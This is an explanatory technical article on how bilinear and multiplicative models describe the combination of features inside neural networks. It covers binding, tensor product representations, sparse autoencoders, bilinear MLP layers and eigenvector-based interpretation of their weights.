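# Bilinear and multiplicative models of how neural network features combine

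## Why adding features loses who goes with what

Bilinear and multiplicative models describe how a neural network combines the pieces of information inside it. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal numbers. The field's standard tools describe the inside of a network as a sum of named parts, while multiplicative models also describe products of parts. These models include network layers that multiply their inputs, autoencoders with product terms, and tables of derivatives that record how one part changes another. Much of the interest in products comes from the fact that a sum shows which parts are present but not which part goes with which.

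### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, the layer's activation. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces one activation per token. An activation with d numbers is a vector in a space of d dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this mentions Paris". According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

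h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that sums are the natural format for a network because most of its arithmetic consists of linear maps and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

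Networks seem to use more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was rarely active. In such a space a single neuron responds to several unrelated properties, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time does not work well.

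The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way to get the features back out. It is a small second network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from the first. Its encoder turns an activation into a hidden code z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that code:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z has several times as many entries as h. Each entry is a latent, whose value measures how strongly its feature is present, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …). The squared distance pushes the decoder to rebuild h accurately, and the λ term pushes most latents to zero. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents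 and lengthening the columns. A common variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

In an SAE, Dz is a sum, so a latent adds the same vector, scaled by its strength, whatever other latents are active. This is the property that matters for the question of who goes with what. SAEs also have well-known faults, which any method that multiplies latents together inherits. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the latents in a badly tuned SAE never or almost never fire. A general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one has taken over part of its direction (absorption). Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

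### Two people and two cities

Take four features: Alice, Bob, Paris and London. People use the first two places of a four-number activation and cities use the last two. Within their own blocks, Alice is (1, 0), Bob is (0, 1), Paris is (1, 0) and London is (0, 1). In full, then, Alice is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Paris is (0, 0, 1, 0). A text in which Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London gives the sum

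(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

If Alice and Bob trade homes, we add the same four vectors and still get (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum has lost the binding, which is the information about which filler occupies which role. A role is a slot in a structure, such as "resident of Paris", and a filler is the item in the slot, such as Alice. Crowding doesn't cause this loss, because the four directions are perpendicular and there is a dimension for each. An SAE with four latents would reconstruct this activation with no error and still not show who lives where.

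The remedy is to multiply before adding. The outer product of two vectors x and y, written xyᵀ, is the table of every entry of x times every entry of y. Alice's outer product with Paris is a two-by-two table with a 1 in the Alice–Paris cell and zeros elsewhere. Adding one outer product per resident gives a different total for each situation:

| Situation | Sum of the four vectors | Sum of outer products: Alice's row | Sum of outer products: Bob's row |
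|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in Paris, Bob in London | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Alice in London, Bob in Paris | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The upper matrix is the identity, and the lower one is the identity with its rows swapped. Multiplying either matrix from the left by Alice's vector, (1, 0), gives the city where she lives, an operation called unbinding. The identity gives (1, 0), which is Paris, and the swapped matrix gives (0, 1), which is London. Unbinding also works from the right, where multiplying by the vector for Paris gives the person who lives there.

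### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out the general scheme, which began as a reply to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn and their argument that neural networks could not represent structured thought. Break a structure into roles and fillers. Give every role a vector r and every filler a vector f. The tensor product representation of the structure is then

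f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + … + fₖ⊗rₖ,

where f⊗r holds the same numbers as the outer product frᵀ. Neither set of vectors needs the tidy ones and zeros of the example. Smolensky proved that if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others), then unbinding recovers every filler exactly. The exact procedure needs a specially computed unbinding vector for each role. Using the role vector itself also works, up to an overall scale, provided the roles are perpendicular. When they are not, other fillers leak in, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the roles. If the Paris and London vectors had equal length and stood 60 degrees apart, asking for the resident of Paris would return Alice plus half of Bob.

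A poor choice of roles can bring back the original problem. Smolensky gives the example of two strings, "ab" and "cd", with the roles "first letter" and "second letter". Superimposing them gives the same result as superimposing "ad" and "cb". The (1, 1, 1, 1) above has the same problem, because separate blocks for people and cities amount to a tensor product with the roles "person" and "city", and both residents fill the role "person". Smolensky's fix was to define a letter's role by its neighbour, so that a fills the role "comes before b", just as a person can fill the role "resident of Paris".

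The scheme's main drawback is size. The number of entries in a binding is the role's dimension times the filler's, so binding two vectors of length 1,000 takes a million numbers. Nesting makes this much worse, because binding k roles to one filler takes dᵏ⁺¹ entries when each vector has d dimensions (*Recursive Binding on a Budget*, 2026). *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's estimate that a structure five levels deep needs about ten million nodes, which he called "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

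Some binding schemes take less space than the tensor product. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) proves that any binding operation that distributes over addition is a linear function of the tensor product. A network that binds this way within an activation of ordinary size therefore holds a compressed version of the tensor product matrix, and how well this works in practice depends on how much of the matrix the compression preserves.

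### Why squaring the sum does not help

Multiplying after the features have been summed cannot recover who goes with what. If two situations produce exactly the same activation h, then g(h) is the same for both, whatever function g is, and squares, polynomials and deep networks are all functions. In the example, the outer product of (1, 1, 1, 1) with itself is a four-by-four table of ones. Its people-by-cities block has a 1 for each of Alice–Paris, Alice–London, Bob–Paris and Bob–London, which is the identity matrix plus the swapped one. The matrix that records the pairing is f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ, but squaring the sum gives (f₁ + f₂)(r₁ + r₂)ᵀ in this block.

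*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to define binding information as the information a representation carries about which objects, meaning which combinations of features, are in a scene. No decoder can recover information that the representation has lost.

This limit is strict, but it applies only when the two activations are identical, which they seldom will be in a large network. When they differ, products can recover binding information that linear methods miss. Huang and colleagues tested this on DINOv2-Large, an image model, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes. They trained probes (small classifiers that read a property off an activation) on the single vector with which the model summarises a picture. Linear probes recovered 0.8 per cent of the binding information beyond what the list of features already explained. Quadratic probes,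 which weight the product of every pair of entries, recovered 37.9 per cent, and a deep network recovered only slightly more, 42.4 per cent. Pairwise products therefore captured most of the binding information that the probes could recover from that vector. Huang and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

The limit is stricter for tools that start from an SAE's latents. Two activations can have the same latents but differ in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Products of those latents will then also be the same.

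### Conjunction is not binding

A conjunction is an output that depends on two features being present together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) gives the example of "star" and "coffee", which together suggest Starbucks. An ordinary SAE must either use a separate latent for Starbucks or add its star and coffee vectors, and that sum represents only stars and coffee. PolySAE is an SAE whose decoder also has product terms, so it can add another vector in proportion to the product of the two latents' activations, z_star × z_coffee.

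Koromilas and colleagues say that an additive decoder cannot distinguish the composition "Starbucks" from a mere co-occurrence of star and coffee. That is right, but a product term alone cannot always distinguish them either. If the two latents take the same values in both cases, so does their product. The product term does add a direction that is used only when both latents are active.

Detecting conjunctions is not enough for binding. When Alice, Bob, Paris and London are all active, Alice × Paris, Alice × London, Bob × Paris and Bob × London all equal 1, so a perfect conjunction detector reports all four pairs and doesn't show who goes with which city. Conjunction and binding are easy to confuse because they give the same answer when a text contains one person and one city. A fair test of binding needs at least two people and two cities, and must swap which person goes with which city.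 Koromilas and colleagues present their product terms as a tractable descendant of Smolensky's. The algebra is related, but Smolensky multiplies each filler by its own role and then adds the results, whereas products of latents pair all the active latents with one another.

### Three meanings of "multiplicative"

"Multiplicative" can describe a representation, a computation or an analysis tool. A representation is multiplicative when the activation itself contains products of filler and role entries. A computation is multiplicative when a layer's output depends on the product of two of its inputs, as in a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element. An analysis tool is multiplicative when the researcher computes the products, as with a quadratic probe or PolySAE's decoder.

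A network's representation, its computation, and the tool used to study it can each be multiplicative without the others being so. Smolensky's earlier, shorter paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, first describes the product pattern using role and filler units that are only "imagined". A network could hold that pattern without any of its parts performing a multiplication. The paper then gives a separate design for a network that computes the pattern, using junctions that multiply their incoming signals. Conversely, a layer can multiply a "star" feature by a "coffee" feature and write the result along one ordinary "Starbucks" direction, which makes the resulting representation additive. A quadratic probe can also succeed on a network that never multiplies the two quantities itself.

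*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that although an SAE's decoder combines features linearly, their effects on the model's output may not be additive, because later layers can make those effects reinforce or suppress one another.

### Other ways to compose vectors, and what a dictionary would miss

Outer products are only one way for a network to keep track of relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the proposals, starting with a scene in which a duck sits on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same sum whichever animal is on top.

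The simplest alternative in their survey is additive matrix binding, which stores the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are two different fixed matrices. This is still a sum, but it keeps the order because x and y are transformed differently. In the example, A copies a person into the first two places, as resident of Paris, and B copies a person into the last two, as resident of London. The two situations become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which are the entries of the two matrices above, read column by column. The plain sum therefore fails because Alice contributes the same vector whatever her role, not because it uses addition.

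Other mechanisms spread a relation over several tokens. The difference between two token vectors may encode how they relate, or one vector may be roughly a fixed linear function of the other. A token may carry a pointer, which is a copy of another token's position. Two tokens may also be bound by matching identifiers, meaning that their projections into a certain subspace are close. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a related subspace, organised by entity and relation indices. Wattenberg and Viégas also list vector symbolic architectures, a family that includes Smolensky's outer products, compressed versions that fit back into n dimensions, and binary codes that shuffle one vector and add it to the other modulo 2.

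Wattenberg and Viégas warn that an SAE could learn duplicates of the same feature, which they call echo features. Under additive matrix binding with m features, a good dictionary would contain about 2m entries, with each feature appearing once as transformed by A and once as transformed by B. An SAE trained on the slot vectors above could learn "Alice in Paris" and "Alice in London" as two unrelated latents. Its dictionary would preserve the binding but lose the fact that both latents concern Alice. Echoes could also mislead attempts to steer a model, because the copy of a feature that best predicts a behaviour may not be the one that causes it.

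Compressed outer products would be worse, because m features can form up to m² pair features. For 10,000 features that is 100 million pairs, many of them too rare for an SAE to learn. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to find when "inspiring architecture" is not. A dictionary might miss identifiers altogether, because they only have to differ from one another within a text and need not form a stable direction across texts. Wattenberg and Viégas call such missed structure "dark matter". They say that these arguments are conjectural and rest on idealised settings.

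They do cite suggestive evidence from real dictionaries. An early SAE study of a language model found no single latent for English prepositions, but did find one for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. If latents like these are products of simpler features, a method that could factor them automatically would recover those features and help organize the catalogue.

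## The bilinear layer written as a third-order tensor

Bilinear layers are a good starting point for studying products of features because a researcher can work out from their weights exactly which products they compute and how much each contributes to the output. They also differ only slightly from a layer that most large language models use.

### From a gated layer to a bilinear one

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then transform each token's activation on its own. An MLP of the older sort multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, applies ReLU and multiplies by a second matrix P:

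MLP(x) = P ReLU(Wx)

Most current language models, Gemma and Qwen among them, use some form of gated linear unit (GLU) instead, as Queiruga (2026) notes in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*. A GLU has a third matrix, V:

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and σ is a nonlinear function. The factor σ(Vx) is the gate, which scales each entry of Wx. In the popular version known as SwiGLU, σ is Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Removing σ leaves a bilinear layer:

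Bilinear(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits the bilinear layer to a 2016 paper on gated units by Dauphin and colleagues, who credited a 2007 language model by Mnih and Hinton.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a single hidden unit, meaning one entry of (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). Write wₐ and vₐ for row a of W and of V. The value of unit a is a product of two ordinary weighted sums, and it can be rearranged:

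(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The table in the middle, wₐvₐᵀ, is the unit's interaction matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. Stacking the interaction matrices of all the hidden units gives an array with three indices, bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ, which is a third-order tensor. P then mixes the hidden units into outputs, and since P is linear it folds straight in:

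tₒᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₒₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ

Each output o has its own interaction matrix, Tₒ, and its value is xᵀTₒx. Similarly, the output along any direction u in the output space, such as a feature direction, is xᵀQx, where the interaction matrix Q is the sum of the matrices Tₒ, each weighted by the corresponding entry of u.

The network stores the three matrices, not the full tensor. In a small language model that Pearce and colleagues trained, activations have 512 entries and each MLP has 2,048 hidden units, so the three matrices hold about 3.1 million weights. The full tensor would have 512³ entries, or about 134 million. Logan Riggs's post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes the matrices as a compressed form of the tensor called a CP decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of outer products.

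Biases fit into the same scheme. If the layer adds a constant b to one factor and c to the other, a hidden unit computes

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc.

Appending a 1 to x, b to w and c to v turns (w·x + b)(v·x + c) back into a product without separate bias terms. The interaction matrix gains an extra row and column, which hold the weights on single inputs, and their shared corner holds the constant. Without biases, the layer can weigh only products of pairs of inputs, so doubling x quadruples the output and reversing the sign of x leaves it unchanged. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases did not harm their language models, although biases helped on a toy task that needed a threshold. They also warn that training often fails to use the extra freedom biases give.

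### Only the symmetric part counts

Suppose the layer computes y = x₁x₂. The obvious weights are w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which give an interaction matrix with a single 1 in its top right corner. Swapping w and v moves the 1 to the bottom left but doesn't change y, so different interaction matrices can give the same output for every input.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(B + Bᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(B − Bᵀ). The antisymmetric part contributes nothing when the same vector stands on both sides. Its entry for (i, j) is minus its entry for (j, i), while xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, so the terms cancel in pairs. For the input (3, 4):

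| Matrix | First row | Second row | xᵀBx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 12 |
| Symmetric part | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Antisymmetric part | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | 6 − 6 = 0 |

Researchers therefore replace every interaction matrix with its symmetric part. Each output then has a single matrix, regardless of which pair of weight matrices training produced. This matrix always has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which the analysis of individual layers relies on.

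### What the symmetry means for roles and fillers

The layer's two input matrices, W and V, receive copies of the same vector, and nothing about the copies marks one as the role and the other as the filler. Having two matrices therefore does not ensure that W picks out roles, V picks out fillers, and the layer binds them by multiplying each filler by its role.

If Alice contributes the vector a and Bob the vector b, whether teaching or learning, then "Alice teaches Bob" and "Bob teaches Alice" both give x = a + b, and the layer gives the same output for both. A hidden unit with w = a and v = b computes the same function as one with w = b and v = a, so it cannot be read as a detector for Alice as teacher and Bob as pupil.

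The layer can distinguish the sentences if the roles lie in different directions, as in additive matrix binding. If the first two entries of the activation represent the teacher and the last two represent the pupil, "Alice teaches Bob" is (1, 0, 0, 1), and a unit that computes x₁x₄ outputs 1 for this sentence and 0 for "Bob teaches Alice". The activation already contains the binding before the layer multiplies anything.

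A bilinear layer can also build a tensor product representation, but only for one filler-role pair at a time. If one block of the activation holds a filler with two entries and another holds a role with two entries, four hidden units can compute all four products, which make up Smolensky's outer product. If the input is the sum of two pairs, the layer returns every filler multiplied by every role, just as squaring the sum did for Alice, Bob, Paris and London.

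### One weight for each triple of features

A table of products of raw activation entries is hard to interpret, and SAE features are a better choice of axes. Write the layer's input as a sum of feature directions, x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its column in the decoder. A second SAE, which researchers train on the layer's output, has an encoder direction e_c for each output latent c. Let Q_c be the interaction matrix for that direction. The weight on input features i and j for output latent c is then

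t̃_cᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀ Q_c dⱼ

and the output latent is approximately ReLU(Σᵢⱼ t̃_cᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ). An ordinary MLP does not allow this change of axes, because its ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately and a combination of hidden units does not pass through it intact.

These weights closely match the idea of a conjunction. For two different features, t̃_cᵢⱼ and t̃_cⱼᵢ are equal, so together they add 2t̃_cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ to the output latent before its ReLU. This term is what the two features contribute jointly, beyond their separate effects. Its coefficient, 2t̃_cᵢⱼ, is also the second derivative of the sum inside the ReLU with respect to zᵢ and zⱼ, and in a bilinear layer it is the same for every input.

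The full table is enormous, but any one token uses little of it. For their smallest language model, Pearce and colleagues used SAEs with 2,048 latents, four times the number of entries in the activation, and let 30 be active per token. With SAEs of that size for both the input and the output, there are 2,048³, or about 8.6 billion, triples of one output and two inputs. Merging the mirror-image pairs leaves about 4.3 billion distinct weights. On a single token, 30 active input latents form 465 pairs, counting each latent's pairing with itself, and combining these with 30 active outputs gives 13,950 triples. A token therefore uses only about three in every million distinct weights.

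The weights describe the layer exactly, but the SAE only approximates the activation. The layer also multiplies the SAE's reconstruction error by each active feature and by itself, and the table of features omits these terms.

### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey (2023) suggested in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that these layers might suit interpretability. The note starts from a gap in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), which analyses transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. Each attention layer has several heads, which copy information from other tokens. In a one-layer model of this kind, everything else is linear once the attention weights are given. The output is then a sum of paths, one running directly from the input token to the prediction and one through each head, and researchers can study each path separately.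 This decomposition does not work for models with MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Sharkey showed that a bilinear MLP fits back into it. In a one-layer transformer the MLP's input is e + Σₕ aₕ, where e is the token's own embedding and aₕ is what head h has brought from elsewhere. For one output direction with interaction matrix Q, the layer computes

eᵀQe + Σₕ aₕᵀQe + Σₕ eᵀQaₕ + Σₕ Σₕ′ aₕᵀQaₕ′.

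The first term pairs the token with itself. The two middle sums pair the token with each head's output, and they are equal when Q is symmetric. The last sum pairs the heads' outputs with one another. A model with 12 heads has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, each a separate path through the network. The expansion leaves out normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, even though they depend on the text. Sharkey worked out the expansion for one layer and left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

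The note also classifies layers by how their input features interact. In a linear layer, each feature contributes to the output independently. In a bilinear layer, the output is a sum over pairs of features. In an ordinary MLP, one feature's contribution can depend on all the others at once. For example, the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 when three on–off features are all present and 0 when any are missing. The restriction to pairs makes a bilinear layer easy to analyse, but it also prevents a single layer from computing this function, even with single-feature terms and a constant added.

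Sharkey hoped that even if a network represents exponentially many features, too many to list, it might be enough to understand how the network builds them from a smaller set of simpler ones. Sharkey saw no way to start doing this for ordinary MLPs. One can describe a ReLU layer as Wx multiplied by a list of ones and zeros, but one has to run the layer to find out which entries are ones. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding multiplier is another linear map of the input. Sharkey called this part of the note speculative. It suggested studying the largest entries of the tensor and applying standard tensor decompositions, and reported no experiments.

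### What a bilinear layer costs

Few developers would adopt an interpretable layer that made their models much worse, and Shazeer's 2020 experiments gave the first sign that bilinear layers would not. Shazeer compared versions of T5, a Google text model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, on filling in missing stretches of text. Gated layers, including the bilinear layer, have three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. After 524,288 training steps, the ordinary ReLU model had a loss of 1.677 (lower is better) and the bilinear model 1.648. The two best gated versions reached 1.633 and 1.636. Shazeer attributed the success of gating to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation for it.

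Queiruga has since proposed an explanation. When a ReLU gate is open, its unit computes an exact quadratic, so a GLU fits a curve with pieces of parabolas, while an ordinary MLP uses straight segments. On a one-dimensional curve, a GLU's error fell roughly as the inverse cube of the number of parameters, while an MLP's fell roughly as the inverse square. This helps explain GLUs but does not apply to bilinear layers, which have no gates to divide the curve into pieces. A bilinear layer with a single input computes one parabola however many hidden units it has.

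Later small-scale comparisons mostly agree with Shazeer's. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) trained even smaller models on the same stories and also trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives the final losses.

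| Experiment | ReLU gate | Swish gate (SwiGLU) | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, text filling | 1.645 | 1.636 | 1.648 |
| Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories, equal data | 1.332 | 1.321 | 1.337 |
| Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories, equal training time | 1.337 | 1.336 | 1.337 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, TinyStories | 1.902 | 1.904 | 1.907 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, MNIST | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, Fashion-MNIST | 0.532 | 0.361 | 0.567 |

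SwiGLU and the bilinear layer perform similarly on text. In Pearce and colleagues' test, SwiGLU needed 6 per cent less data to reach the same loss, but each of its steps took longer, so it had no advantage at equal training time. Bilinear layers do worse on images, though by less than the losses suggest. The bilinear classifier matched SwiGLU's accuracy of 97.8 per cent on MNIST and was about two percentage points behind on Fashion-MNIST. Abohwo and Mosen point out that squaring makes gradients vanish for small inputs and explode for large ones. They propose a milder gate that keeps the eigenvectors similar, but a layer with any nonlinear gate can no longer be written exactly as a tensor.

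At a larger size, about 500 million parameters, Riggs found bilinear and SwiGLU layers "basically the same" in the training needed to reach a fixed loss. The tensor-based variants did much worse at a smaller size, but Riggs attributes this to training code tuned for the standard design at that size, so it is hard to infer a trend. Near-equality in small models also may not hold in larger ones. In *Training nGPT* (2026), SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU, another simple alternative, grew with scale in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The lead reached 1 per cent of the training loss, which could amount to a 20 to 25 per cent speed-up in pretraining. That comparison did not include bilinear layers, so it is unclear whether they follow the same pattern.

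Developers could also convert an existing model. Swish is defined as Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), where β is an adjustable constant. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half and the gate becomes linear, so lowering β from 1 to 0 turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They lowered β over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion.

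An earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), *Weight-based Decomposition*, shows that the gap shrinks with further training. After 105 million tokens, the converted model had a validation loss of 2.450, against 2.294 for the unconverted copy. After 500 million, its loss was down to 2.354 and still improving, while the copy's had levelled off. Switching the gate off at once worked as well as doing it gradually. The conversion takes little training compared with the 3 trillion tokens used to train TinyLlama originally. But Pearce and colleagues caution that it may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, so findings about the converted model may not apply to the original.

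### Approximating ordinary layers with polynomials

Another option is to keep the network unchanged and find the quadratic function closest to it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas that do this for MLPs and GLUs with one hidden layer. The closest quadratic has an interaction matrix for each output, so the tools used on bilinear layers also apply to it.

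Which approximation is closest depends on the inputs over which error is measured. Belrose and Rigg assume that inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a known mean and covariance, and minimise the average squared error over it. This simplifies the algebra because each hidden unit's weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian. By Stein's lemma, the best linear approximation replaces each ReLU unit with a linear one, scaled by the share of inputs on which the unit is active, and adjusts the constant. The best quadratic approximation is the best linear fit after every product xᵢxⱼ is added to the list of inputs. Finding it requires averages over several variables at once, which Belrose and Rigg reduce to integrals over a single variable.

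A single ReLU unit shows how good the fit can be. If its input y follows the standard bell curve, the best quadratic is approximately

ReLU(y) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5y + 0.2y².

The best straight line accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance in the unit's output, and the quadratic for about 97 per cent. The quadratic is a good approximation for typical inputs but can fail badly for unusual ones. It is almost exactly right at y = −2 and y = 2, but at y = −4, which is very rare under the bell curve, it gives 1.4 where the true value is 0.

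Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. At the end of training, the quadratic explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial inputs, drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the digits. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the exact solution requires about 95 billion covariances between them. Belrose and Rigg therefore used the formulas to compute the quadratic for standard Gaussian inputs, where most of these covariances are zero, and then improved it by gradient descent.

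The approximations capture something that the network uses. The best linear one depends on only ten directions in the space of images. When Belrose and Rigg removed the four most important directions from every test image, the original network's accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Removing all ten left it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. From somewhere between 500 and 1,000 training steps until about step 4,000, the linear approximation got rapidly worse while the quadratic one hardly changed, so what the network learned in that period was mostly pairwise interactions.

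Belrose and Rigg did not try the method on a transformer. When activations have tens of thousands of entries, a quadratic is the highest-degree polynomial that anyone could compute this way. They acknowledge that their approach can do little to interpret a layer if its best quadratic approximation is poor.

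## Reading features and circuits from the weights of one bilinear layer

In the small language model that Pearce and colleagues trained, the interaction matrix for a single output direction is 512 by 512, with about 262,000 entries. Few entries mean anything alone, so a researcher has to choose which combinations to look at. Pearce and colleagues offer three methods, and the choice depends on whether the researcher already has meaningful features for both the layer's inputs and outputs, only its outputs, or neither.

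When both inputs and outputs are expressed as features, the change of axes described above gives one weight for each combination of two input features and one output feature, and researchers can sort these weights by size. The features need not come from an SAE; in an earlier one-layer model of children's stories, Pearce and colleagues used tokens as the features. For a given output token, they looked up the weight on each pair of the current token and an earlier token that an attention head had copied. When the output was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. They found this rule for opening reported speech without running the model on any text.

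### Eigenvectors, when only the output is known

Often a researcher knows what an output means but has no good features for the input. In that case Pearce and colleagues use the eigenvectors of the output's interaction matrix Q. An eigenvector is a direction v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because Q is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, where d is the number of inputs, and the output becomes a weighted sum of squares:

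xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

This is exactly the same function as before, but each term now involves only one direction. The terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value matter most, and keeping the top k of them gives the closest k-term approximation to Q.

The simplest conjunction, y = x₁x₂, shows what this does to a product of two features. Its symmetric interaction matrix has the eigenvalues +0.5 and −0.5, and the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two inputs:

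x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum term | Difference term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A conjunction of two features appears as a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs. Each eigenvector mixes the two features: for "star" and "coffee", one would point along "star plus coffee" and the other along "star minus coffee". Their contributions cancel when only one feature is present, and only the sum's contribution remains when both are.

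For a single product, adding and subtracting the two eigenvectors gives the original factors back. This stops working when the layer adds two products together. Take the four features from the example of the two residents, and suppose that an output is

Alice × Paris + Bob × London.

For every possible input, this equals

½(Alice + Bob)(Paris + London) + ½(Alice − Bob)(Paris − London).

Both expressions have the same interaction matrix, so the matrix alone cannot show whether the layer pairs Alice with Paris or "Alice plus Bob" with "Paris plus London". The matrix's eigenvectors are not unique either, because its eigenvalues, 0.5 and −0.5, each occur twice. A researcher who already knows that Alice and Paris are features can resolve this by reading the interactions directly. Even then, the weights show which pairs the layer responds to, not who lives where in a particular text.

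### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvectors on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer between a linear embedding and a linear output. These models don't require a sparse autoencoder, because each digit or type of clothing has its own direction in the output weights. The embedding weights map each eigenvector back to pixel space, where it can be viewed as an image.

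Few of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were often recognisable as images. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two match the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors match shapes that are evidence against a digit, such as the stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the top eigenvectors detect edges, including the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers.

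These pictures can also help explain mistakes. The model misclassified one 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the top eigenvector for 7, while the eigenvectors for 2 match more curved strokes. The pictures can also reveal overfitting. Without noise in the training images, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge, where digits rarely appear. Adding noise during training removed most of this weight.

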